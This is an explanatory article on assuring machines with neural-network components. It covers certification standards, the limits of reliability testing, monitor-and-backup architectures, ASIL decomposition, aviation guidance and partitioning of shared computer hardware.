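# Partitioned Architectures and Dissimilar Backups for Systems with Machine-Learned Components

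## What problem do these designs solve, and what are their parts?

Safety-critical systems are machines, such as aircraft, trains, cars and reactors, whose failure can kill people or do serious damage. Software has controlled large parts of them for decades, and engineers have a demanding process for showing that this software is fit for use. That process does not suit neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the network's outputs match a large body of examples. Engineers cannot check the steps by which the network recognises a pedestrian, because nobody wrote them down.

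Manufacturers want to use networks anyway, because they do some tasks better than hand-written code, above all interpreting camera images. One response is to leave the network unassured and build the rest of the machine so that the network's mistakes do little harm. The learned component (any part whose behaviour comes from training on data) runs in a partition, a protected share of the computer's memory, processor time and devices that other software cannot disturb. A monitor checks the component's behaviour or the machine's state against a safety condition. If the machine is at risk of violating that condition, a backup controller takes over. Engineers build the backup by conventional methods so that a single design fault is less likely to make both the backup and the learned component fail.

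### What conventional assurance asks of software

Assurance is confidence supported by evidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides classical assurance into intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the requirements describe what the machine should do, correctness means that the software meets those requirements, and innocuity means that anything else in the software does no unacceptable harm.

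DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, turns these aims into a long list of specific objectives. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed the standard with a neural network in mind in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*.

Development starts from a written specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that for a learned component, the specification is in effect the set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs. They cannot write the missing requirements by hand, because nobody knows how to state in terms of pixels that an image contains a car. A network can also give the right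 answers on its training examples for a bad reason. The same report describes a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

DO-178C then requires a trace in both directions between each requirement and the code that implements it. A reviewer can trace a line of source code to the requirement it serves, but cannot do this for a learned weight. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean that describes the link between requirements and implementation in a machine-learning system as "statistical rather than deterministic".

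A network with frozen weights is deterministic in that the same image always produces the same output. However, the link between its requirements and its behaviour is statistical. Training makes correct behaviour likely on inputs that resemble the training examples, but no line of reasoning connects a given requirement to a given set of weights.

The standard also requires tests to exercise the whole structure of the code. Depending on how critical the software is, testers must show that they have run every statement, that every decision has gone both ways, and that each condition inside a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. On ordinary code, these measures expose branches that the tests missed. A network has hardly any branches, because it is a short loop of multiplications and additions that runs in full on every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one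 randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage, so the tester met the objective but learned almost nothing. Treating the weights as a data file does not help, because DO-178C then requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If nobody can inspect the network's reasoning, engineers can instead run it for a long time and count failures, but this works only for modest reliability targets, not for aviation's.

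The figure usually quoted for civil transport aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that is for just one of the many systems on board.

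Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through t hours without one is then e^(−λt). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would survive it with a probability of only 1 − C. Solving for t gives

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, the failure-free time required is about 3 divided by the target failure rate, so demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure.

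Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure should put its chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that this would take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

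Road targets are looser, but still too strict to demonstrate practically by test driving. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) takes a human baseline of 1.42 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile and calculates that a car would need about 844 million failure-free miles to demonstrate half that rate at 95% confidence, with a safety factor of 2.

Fixing faults as they appear does little to shorten the testing, because the easy faults are found first and the remaining ones are rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* extrapolates from one program's debugging record to a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so some of the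 earlier test evidence no longer applies. Retraining is a difficult case because it can change every weight at once.

Using prior knowledge is the more serious alternative to relying only on testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which surveys statistical studies of autonomous-vehicle safety, notes that it may bring advantages over counting miles alone. But the argument needs a lot of prior knowledge. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. Testing alone was never enough for conventional software either. There, some of the prior belief can come from the specification, the traces and a simple design, although Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even these could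 justify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for complex software. Most of those grounds are missing for a neural network.

### Bounding the network's authority

Standards set the rigour required of each component by assigning it an integrity level, which reflects the harm its failure could cause. DO-178C levels run from A, where failure is catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Road vehicles use the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs in the opposite direction, from A as the lowest level to D as the highest. Components rated below ASIL A are classed as QM (quality management only) and have no special safety requirements. The road standard also permits ASIL decomposition, which splits a safety requirement between independent redundant elements so that an element may have a lower rating.

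How much harm a component can do depends on its control authority, which is how far its output can move the machine without another component's approval. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) considers three versions of a system that reads runway signs from a camera. If the system only informs the pilots, who keep watching for themselves, it can have design assurance level D. If it triggers cockpit warnings or automatic braking, it needs level C. If it feeds a system that taxis the aircraft with no pilot in control, it needs level B or A. All three versions recognise signs, but the required level rises with the control authority given to their output.

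Dmitriev and colleagues found in an earlier paper that a network can meet every DO-178C objective that applies at level D. The objectives it cannot meet, on tracing and structural coverage, apply only at higher levels. An engineer who cannot strengthen the evidence for a network can therefore give it less authority and assure the system through the parts that keep the network within bounds.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI" and firmly favor the latter. They would treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside at runtime. The National Academies focus more on the component itself, and call for redesigned networks that maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operating domain. An engineer can pursue both approaches, but only the architectural one works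 with networks that fall short of that standard.

Designers bound a network's authority in five main ways, and often combine them:

- The network only gives advice, and a person or a conventional system decides what to do with it.
- Conventional software limits the network's commands, for example by capping the steering angle, so that even the worst command stays tolerable.
- A partition isolates the network, so that a crash or a runaway computation cannot disturb other software, though a bad command can still get out through the proper interface.
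- A parallel dissimilar channel, meaning a second chain from sensing to output built in a different way, performs the same function, and the system withholds the output when the two disagree.
- A monitor watches the network or the machine and hands control to a backup controller when safety is at stake, an arrangement that engineers call the Simplex architecture.

### A car with a lidar brake

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the idea with a self-driving car that has conventional emergency braking. In one possible design, a network takes in camera images and controls the steering, throttle and ordinary braking. A separate channel has its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A short hand-written program calculates the distance to the nearest object in the car's path and how fast the gap is closing, and applies the brakes fully when the car is running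 out of room to stop. The program cannot identify the object, but it does not need to in order to decide when to brake.

The monitor here is the part of the program that checks the gap, and the backup controller is the part that brakes. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. While the gap is longer than that, the car is inside the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep it safe.

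Pairing the network with a separate brake makes a low collision rate easier to demonstrate. Suppose, for illustration, that the network heads for an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and that the brake fails on one such occasion in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives one collision in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 300 million hours without a collision. Demonstrating the two rates separately would take about 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous approach and 30,000 staged obstacles without a brake failure, which a test programme can manage. The multiplication is valid only if the brake is no more likely to fail in situations where the network fails. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, warn engineers not to assume this. A common-cause failure, in which both channels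 fail for the same reason, would undo most of the benefit.

The brake can also make wrong decisions. Leaving the network in control as the car heads towards a pedestrian is a missed intervention, while stopping for a drifting plastic bag with a lorry close behind is a needless one. The brake cannot detect a red traffic light, so it will let the network drive through one at full speed if the junction is empty. Its coverage, the share of the network's dangerous situations that it resolves, depends on which hazards a distance measurement can reveal.

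Opinions differ on whether the monitor may itself use machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in template safety arguments for a British defence laboratory, confine machine learning to the sensor and keep it out of the monitors because monitors need higher assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) are more permissive. Because perception is difficult without machine learning, they allow a monitor to use it if the monitor differs enough from the main system. The lidar brake follows the stricter rule, which limits what it can recognise.

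### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

The brake can be so simple because a car has a safe state, a condition in which engineers assume it does no harm. That state is standing still, although a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway can still be dangerous. A train can also stop to reach a safe state. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the successive systems used in nuclear plants. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system acts if the reactor leaves its normal operating range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the limitation system fails.

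An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup cannot rely on a single action like full braking. The requirement is "continued safe flight and landing", which means the backup has to keep sensing and controlling, perhaps for hours, until the aircraft lands. The backup becomes a flight control system in its own right, and each function it takes on makes it harder to keep simple enough to assure.

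## When do safety standards let a learned component carry a low integrity rating?

A low integrity rating removes most of the demands that a neural network cannot meet. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows a component a low rating if the harm it could cause is slight, rare or easy for a driver to avert, or if an independent element takes on the strict requirement instead. Standards for industrial equipment and aircraft also let an independent element take on the strict requirement, but they differ on how low the original component's rating may then be.

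### How a hazard gets its rating

Engineers working under ISO 26262 list the ways a vehicle function could malfunction and grade each resulting hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries people may not survive). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that turns these grades into an ASIL. When all three grades are 1 or higher, the ASIL depends on the sum of their digits: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

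A driverless car that fails to brake for a pedestrian may kill them (S3). The car encounters pedestrians on most trips (E4) and has no driver who could brake instead (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the braking requirement gets ASIL D. If an attentive driver could normally brake in time, controllability would be C2 and the requirement would get ASIL C, even with the same network in the car.

Some hazards are rated QM from the start, and a network that can cause only those hazards needs no ASIL. For other hazards, designers who want a low rating for the network have to split the safety requirement.

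### Splitting a requirement between two elements

ISO 26262 permits only certain splits. No Magic, a maker of systems-modelling software, lists them in its user manual:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

Engineers keep the original level in brackets, so an ASIL B element derived from an ASIL D requirement is written B(D). They can split it again into two A(D) elements, so a single ASIL D requirement can end up on four ASIL A elements. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts of each split always add up to the original. The sum is only a memory aid, because ASILs grade rigour rather than reliability.

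The standard allows a split only if each element meets the original requirement by itself and the elements are independent. To show independence, engineers analyze dependent failures. They look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or specification mistake, and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one element spreads to the other. In No Magic's procedure, the engineer adds a separate independence requirement to each split, so three requirements replace the original one.

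### A pedestrian-braking requirement at ASIL D

Suppose the requirement is to brake fully when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car is about to run out of room to stop. The designers want a camera network to do this, but they cannot develop it to any ASIL. That rules out C + A and B + B, since both would put the network at ASIL A or higher. The remaining option is D + QM, in which the network is rated QM(D) and a conventional channel, such as the lidar brake described earlier, is rated D(D). Either channel can apply the brakes.

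The lidar channel now has to meet the requirement by itself. It must detect every pedestrian the requirement covers, far enough away for the car to stop, in all the weather and light in which the car may drive. Suppose it detects a person in dark clothing only at 20 metres, but the car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The channel then fails the requirement, and so does the safety case, even if the network detected the same person at 80 metres. The engineers have to improve the lidar, rule out the conditions in which it falls short, or slow the car down. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 20 metres from just under 18 metres per second, ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect.

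The argument for ASIL D therefore depends entirely on the conventional lidar channel and would still hold if the engineers removed the network from the safety case. The network may still prevent many collisions, because it can brake earlier and recognise people whom the lidar misses, but the argument does not count this benefit. Because the system includes the network, the designers must also show that it cannot disturb the lidar channel.

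That job extends to everything the two channels share. A fault in the brake actuators, the power supply or the logic that combines the two braking demands can stop the lidar channel from braking, so all three stay at ASIL D. Partitioning keeps the network's faults from spreading through the computer.

### Needless braking is a separate hazard

A car that brakes fully on a motorway for no reason may be hit from behind. Abbaspour and colleagues give some kinds of unintended braking as examples of ASIL C hazards and some kinds of unwanted deceleration as examples of ASIL D hazards. Engineers therefore need another requirement, for example that the car must not brake hard unless there is an obstacle ahead. Suppose they rate this requirement ASIL C.

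The split that protects against missed pedestrians does not prevent needless braking. Either channel can brake the car, so the network can stop it for a shadow and the lidar channel cannot prevent it. If the network makes this mistake once in 1,000 hours, the car brakes needlessly at least that often, however well the engineers built the lidar channel. Requiring both channels to agree would solve this problem, but a network that missed a pedestrian could then block the lidar channel's correct demand to brake.

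| What can trigger full braking | Brake for a pedestrian (ASIL D) | Do not brake needlessly (ASIL C) |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel | The lidar channel ensures it | The network alone can violate it |
| Both channels together | The network alone can violate it | The lidar channel ensures it |
| The lidar channel only | The lidar channel ensures it | The lidar channel ensures it |

Only the last arrangement lets the network stay at QM for both requirements. The designers can still let the network brake gently, up to a limit that following traffic can cope with, but full braking needs the lidar channel. The needless-braking requirement then has its own split, with the lidar channel at C(C) and the network at QM(C). The lidar channel now has to meet two demanding requirements that conflict, because a more sensitive detection threshold catches more pedestrians but also more harmless objects,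 such as plastic bags.

The same tension appears when engineers set requirements for the network itself. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of a network that detects stop signs. The network must detect a sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path. False detections can cause rear-end collisions, so a separate requirement is that the probability of not reporting a sign where none exists must be above 99% per frame. At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate would still produce a false sign every ten seconds on average. The software that decides to brake therefore has to gather evidence over several frames, which leaves less distance in which to stop.

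### Industrial equipment and aircraft

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) explain that engineers may treat a network as not safety-related under this standard if they make its monitor sufficiently independent, analyse the common-cause and cascading failures that could link the two, and remove the underlying causes. The monitor must meet the integrity level that originally applied to the network, so the result closely resembles D + QM.

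Morikawa and Matsubara compare the monitor with four alternatives: redundant networks, an assessed training process, a measured rate of dangerous failures, and a record of safe use. All four require evidence about the network's outputs, its development, or both. Only the monitor shifts the whole burden of evidence to the surrounding system.

Another possible approach is redundancy. The paper proposes using three or more networks, with different inputs or with different models, training data and development teams. The idea comes from hardware safety, where engineers need no special measures against three or more independent faults occurring together. However, the paper identifies no method besides ASIL decomposition for lowering the integrity level once the hazard analysis has set it. Each network may therefore still need development measures at the original level, which the designers were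 trying to avoid.

Aircraft guidance is stricter about the unassured part than car guidance is. Under ARP4754, SAE International's guidance on developing aircraft systems, a level C operating channel with a level A monitor can satisfy a level A requirement. The monitor carries the highest level, as in a car, but the operating channel must be two steps above the lowest level.

Such a floor makes sense because the low collision rate in the earlier lidar example depended on the brake having to intervene only once in 10,000 hours. If the network's errors required it to intervene every hour, the same brake, which fails one time in 10,000, would allow a collision every 10,000 hours. A QM rating doesn't limit how often the brake may have to intervene, so engineers have to set that limit some other way.

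### How much room aviation leaves for a network

For a level A aircraft function, level C is both the lowest level a learned component can carry and the highest that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will initially accept. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, limits initial acceptance to applications whose learned parts contain no level A or B items. It also rules out lowering the level of items inside a learned part. A designer cannot, for example, put two networks into one such part and assign each a lower level because the other backs it up. EASA attributes these limits partly to its limited experience with the guidance and plans to revisit them.

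Level C is thus the only level left for a network that serves as the operating channel of a level A function. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network cannot comply with DO-178C above level D. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is writing a document to fill this gap. The committee's progress slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a process that covers, up to level C, components that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards.

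The slides do not make clear whether the cap applies to the item or to the function it serves. They express the cap as an item level, which engineers normally assign after taking the architecture into account. On that reading, a level A monitor could bring a network in a level A system within the document's scope. But the slides also tie the cap to the outcome of the functional hazard assessment, which engineers carry out before they settle the architecture. If the committee means that the function itself must be no more critical than level C, the document will be of no use for the most demanding systems, even with a monitor.

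In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the text as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, has a target date of June 2027.

EASA's formal rules are also unfinished. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it applies to systems that assist people (Level 1) or team with them (Level 2). Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to comments or issued a second proposal, which will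 apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. At Level 2, a person must be able to intervene in every decision or action of the system, so the person is a backup. A network supervised only by another machine belongs at Level 3, advanced automation. The European guidance most relevant to unattended backup systems is the least settled, because EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 and reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which it released in June 2026 for comment until 12 August.

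Whichever level applies, engineers must justify any credit they claim for redundancy. Issue 02 advises engineers who duplicate a function to check that the supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. This involves more than looking for shared wires and power supplies, since two channels with no hardware in common can still both fail when a runway is foggy.

### Writing the architecture into the compliance case

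ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by conventional means. It describes run-time assurance, an arrangement of monitor and backup like the Simplex architecture. Developers can therefore use it as a recognised way to present such a design to a regulator.

Older certification criteria do not mention this option. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined whether a neural controller could still satisfy one such set, MIL-HDBK-516C, the United States military's airworthiness criteria. They added a filter between the network and the aircraft that passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones only as much as needed to keep the aircraft within its safety constraints.

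The filter changes what engineers have to prove. Ordinarily they verify the controller and the vehicle, and infer from the two that the aircraft is safe. With a filter, they verify simpler properties of the controller and vehicle, together with the filter itself. The authors went through two sections of the handbook and identified two criteria that a complex network could not readily meet by the prescribed methods:

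- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the control system. The authors conclude that an argument based on the filter can satisfy it without limitation.
- Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation showing that the software does not contribute to hazardous events. The filter satisfies it only in part, because the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent.

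The filter protects only against hazards for which engineers have written a constraint. For those hazards, they still need validated models of the aircraft and its disturbances, measured delays, a reviewed mathematical derivation and tests of unusual cases. The study was done on paper with an abstract design, so it shows how engineers could argue for compliance but not whether a certifying authority would accept the argument.

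Rowanhill and colleagues also did not downgrade the network. They treated every part of the design except the data recorder as supporting safety. Their filter replaced evidence that the network could not supply, whereas D + QM removes the need for the network to have a safety rating.

Cross-industry texts are moving from description to requirements. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function and non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Its successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification. According to the German standards body DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will include requirements on architectures, including designs in which a non-AI safety function protects a system that uses AI. The specification was still in preparation in 2026. The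 comment period on a committee draft of its worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April.

### A network can cause harm without a fault

An ASIL covers malfunctions, such as broken hardware or software that departs from its specification. A network can also cause an accident without malfunctioning, because it is not good enough at its task. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm object that manufacturers often treat a QM rating as proof that a component cannot cause such accidents.

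The example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception function uses machine learning to determine whether the car is on a suitable road. When the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, the function wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car then computes a bad path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

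The hazard analysis grades this S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and so give a rating of QM. The stated justification is that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is allowed. The rating therefore relies on drivers to catch the car's error, but they may not know exactly which conditions the feature needs, and the car's offer suggests that the road is suitable.

The example is weak evidence of danger on real roads, because the authors report no crashes or test results and assume, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk is too high. It does show that a component can, in principle, be QM and still contribute to a severe accident without any fault.

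The point applies with more force to the braking design than to their own example. The hands-off feature got its QM rating directly from the hazard analysis, with no strict requirement assigned to another channel. The braking design looks much safer because an ASIL D lidar channel backs up the network, but ASIL D concerns whether that channel works as specified. Its program may calculate every distance correctly and still miss a pedestrian whose wet black coat reflects too little laser light. If the network misses the same person, the car hits them even though both channels are working as built.

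### What the other road standards add

ISO 26262 was never meant to cover this kind of failure. Its companion, ISO 21448, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when a function performs too poorly or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe the standard, engineers must assess the residual risk of any such hazard whose severity and controllability grades are both above zero. Exposure is not part of this test, so a hazard rated QM because the situation is rare still needs an assessment. The hands-off feature needs one too, because both of its grades are above zero.

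Engineers then compare the risk with an acceptance criterion. They may require the function to be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces, or require its benefits to outweigh any new risks. They use this criterion to set measurable targets for particular kinds of scenario, then test whether the function meets them in simulation, on test tracks and on roads.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies the same division to AI. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for poor performance, and it adapts TR 5469's patterns for redundant architectures to road vehicles. It applies wherever engineers can foreseeably assign safety requirements to AI. A network with no ASIL can therefore be in scope if the analysis of poor performance leads to requirements on it.

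So the standards already address much of the objection. In practice, though, a manufacturer that stops work on a component once it gets a QM rating will never do the analysis that would reveal the hazard. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves much to judgement. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied, and change too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. Engineers have to build an argument for each project instead. In Hawkins's account, they must choose architectural or development measures that reduce the risk from AI errors, and argue that those measures are effective.

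To illustrate this process, Abbaspour and colleagues allow the road-recognition function one false classification in ten hours and give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an overall target. At 100 kilometres per hour, the function could make one false classification every 1,000 kilometres, or up to 1,000 in a million kilometres, of which only one may end in an undesired event. If the safety argument relies on a backup channel to stop the other 999, engineers have to measure how often it does so, because an ASIL D rating does not provide that number.

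## How is a learned component kept from disturbing the rest of the system?

A QM-rated network may share a computer with ASIL D software only if no failure of the network can make that software fail. *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a white paper from the software toolmaker TASKING, explains that ISO 26262 calls this condition freedom from interference. According to AUTOSAR (2024), a consortium that standardises car software, the only alternative is to develop all the software on the computer to the highest ASIL that any of it requires. Nobody can do that for a network, so designers have to ensure freedom from interference.

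Aircraft makers traditionally gave each function its own computer. This contained faults well, but each extra computer added cost, weight and heat. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, Rushby (1999) says that a shared computer should contain faults as effectively as a system in which each function has its own processor and dedicated wiring. An alternative version of this rule is that the behaviour and performance of software in one partition must not depend on the software in any other. Engineers can then test the safety software with the other partitions empty, and the results still hold after the learned component is installed in one of them.

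### Memory, time and messages

The simplest kind of interference is a write to the wrong memory address. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. Processors guard against this with a memory management unit, which checks every address a program uses against a table. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, gives each partition its own area of memory, and only the kernel can change the table. If the network's software tries to write outside its area, the hardware blocks the write and alerts the operating system.

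Memory protection may not cover the hardware that runs a neural network. AUTOSAR warns that on some chips the protection unit sits inside a single processor core and checks only that core. Other cores, and devices that access memory directly, bypass it. An accelerator, the specialised processor that runs most large networks, is often such a device. One solution is to put checks on the bus that connects the cores and devices to memory. For example, Texas Instruments' Jacinto processors have built-in firewalls that restrict bus transactions according to preset rules.

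In aviation, the model for sharing processor time is ARINC 653, which defines the interface between an aircraft computer's operating system and its applications. The current edition of its core volume is ARINC's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 1, Required Services* (2024). Each application has a partition, and the operating system runs the partitions in a fixed cycle. For example, a 50-millisecond cycle might give the first 10 milliseconds to a monitor, the next 30 to a neural network and the last 10 to data logging. If the neural network enters an endless loop, the operating system still suspends it after 30 milliseconds, and the monitor starts its next turn on schedule.

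Car operating systems built to AUTOSAR's specifications limit how long each task may run, how long it may lock a shared resource and how often it may start. A watchdog also checks that tasks report when they should. One of its checks measures the time between two points in a task, but only when the task reaches the second point, so it never detects a task that hangs in between. Engineers need a further check that is triggered when a task's regular reports stop.

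Partitions still have to exchange data, but under ARINC 653 they cannot share memory directly. Each writes to a port, and the operating system carries the message along a route that engineers fixed in advance. A sampling port holds only the latest message, which suits steering commands because the reader never has to work through old ones. AUTOSAR's message protection adds a counter, an identifier and a checksum. The receiver can use these to detect missing, repeated, misdirected or corrupted messages, and a timeout to detect when messages stop arriving.

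The mechanism that enforces the partitions must be at least as trustworthy as the most critical function it protects. Rushby sees an advantage in a minimal kernel, with most operating-system services running inside the partitions, because the separation then depends on much less code. A hypervisor applies the same idea to whole operating systems, running each in its own partition as if on a separate computer.

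Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes a warning that compliance with the standard interface ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. The standard defines what the partitioning software must offer, but engineers still have to show that their particular computer provides it.

### Why neural networks strain the separation

The software that neural networks need is part of the difficulty. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow are large, depend on outside libraries and usually run on a full operating system such as Linux. The frameworks' developers did not follow safety practices and optimised for average speed rather than the slowest case. A hypervisor can deal with much of this by confining Linux and everything running on it to one partition.

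Shared hardware is harder to divide. The time windows in the example above keep the network and the monitor from using the same core at once, but a network on an accelerator or another core can run at the same time as the monitor. The two then compete for the cache (a small, fast store for recently used data) and for memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves to and from main memory). According to *SP-IMPact* (2025), hypervisors that assign cores and memory permanently keep partitions out of each other's memory, but one partition can still slow another down.

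Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured how much a language model slows other jobs on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer whose main processor and graphics processor (GPU) share one memory. They ran four routine jobs on the main processor, including mapping obstacles from lidar scans and estimating distances from two camera images. The jobs slowed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 when a language model generated text on the GPU. The same test on a server whose GPU had its own memory produced no slowdown. One eight-billion-parameter model moves about 15 gigabytes of data to produce a single token, roughly a word or part of one, while the typical robot jobs they list move at most 1.6 gigabytes per run.

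On such a computer, tests with the network's partition empty are misleading, because a monitor that takes 20 milliseconds on an idle machine would take 34 to 50 milliseconds at the measured slowdowns once the network starts.

Restricting the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing blocks barely helped the other jobs, and slowing the GPU's clock made the model slower while freeing little bandwidth. The computer also has no counters for each program's bandwidth use and no direct way to ration it.

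Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, works around these gaps by dividing the model's work into groups of layers whose memory traffic is known in advance. It lets a group run only when the jobs on the main processor can absorb the predicted delay. Of the approaches tested, only Ripple consistently kept missed deadlines within a 2% target while also meeting the deadlines of a vision model on the GPU. But for a monitor that runs 20 times a second, 2% means a missed deadline every 2.5 seconds on average. The pauses also depend on code inside the software that runs the model, which a safety case treats as untrusted, so an assured monitor needs a limit that this software cannot bypass.

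Hypervisors can impose two such limits. Cache partitioning reserves part of the cache for each partition, and bandwidth reservation caps the number of memory accesses a partition may make in a set period. How well they work depends on the chip. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) found that, on Nvidia's Orin processor, a vision program ran slower with either of two ways of dividing the cache than with no division. Moving the interfering program to a different cluster of cores left little or no measurable slowdown.

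Neither limit covers power or heat. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) reports that power was a limiting factor when networks ran in parallel on a small Nvidia board, so the researchers repeated the experiments on a board with twice the maximum power. Heat also crosses partitions. Zhang and Ma's computer slows its clocks as it warms up. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) includes a core overheating and causing a shutdown in its list of ways one fault can affect other cores.

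Physical separation avoids most of these problems. AUTOSAR sketches a design with a QM(D) driving computer beside a separate ASIL D(D) safety computer. Texas Instruments offers a compromise called a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own voltage supply, clock, reset and peripherals, which can keep working if the rest of the chip crashes. Separate computers also protect against processor failure, but Rushby stresses that partitioning does not, because every function on a processor stops when the processor fails. Small robots and drones, however, may lack the room or power for a second computer.

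### Two domains on one chip

Nesti and colleagues built their platform for machines of this kind. It puts a "rich" domain, which runs the neural network, and a "safe" domain, which runs everything critical, on a single AMD chip under a hypervisor called CLARE. It works as follows:

1. Before the machine starts, engineers assign each domain its own processor cores, memory and devices. CLARE enforces the assignment while the machine runs.
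2. CLARE partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth, so that heavy work in the rich domain has less effect on the safe one.
3. The safe domain reads the sensors it relies on and passes the measurements to the rich domain through a dedicated channel.
4. The network computes a command and returns it through a second channel.
5. The safe domain decides whether to use that command or its own controller's, and it alone drives the motors.

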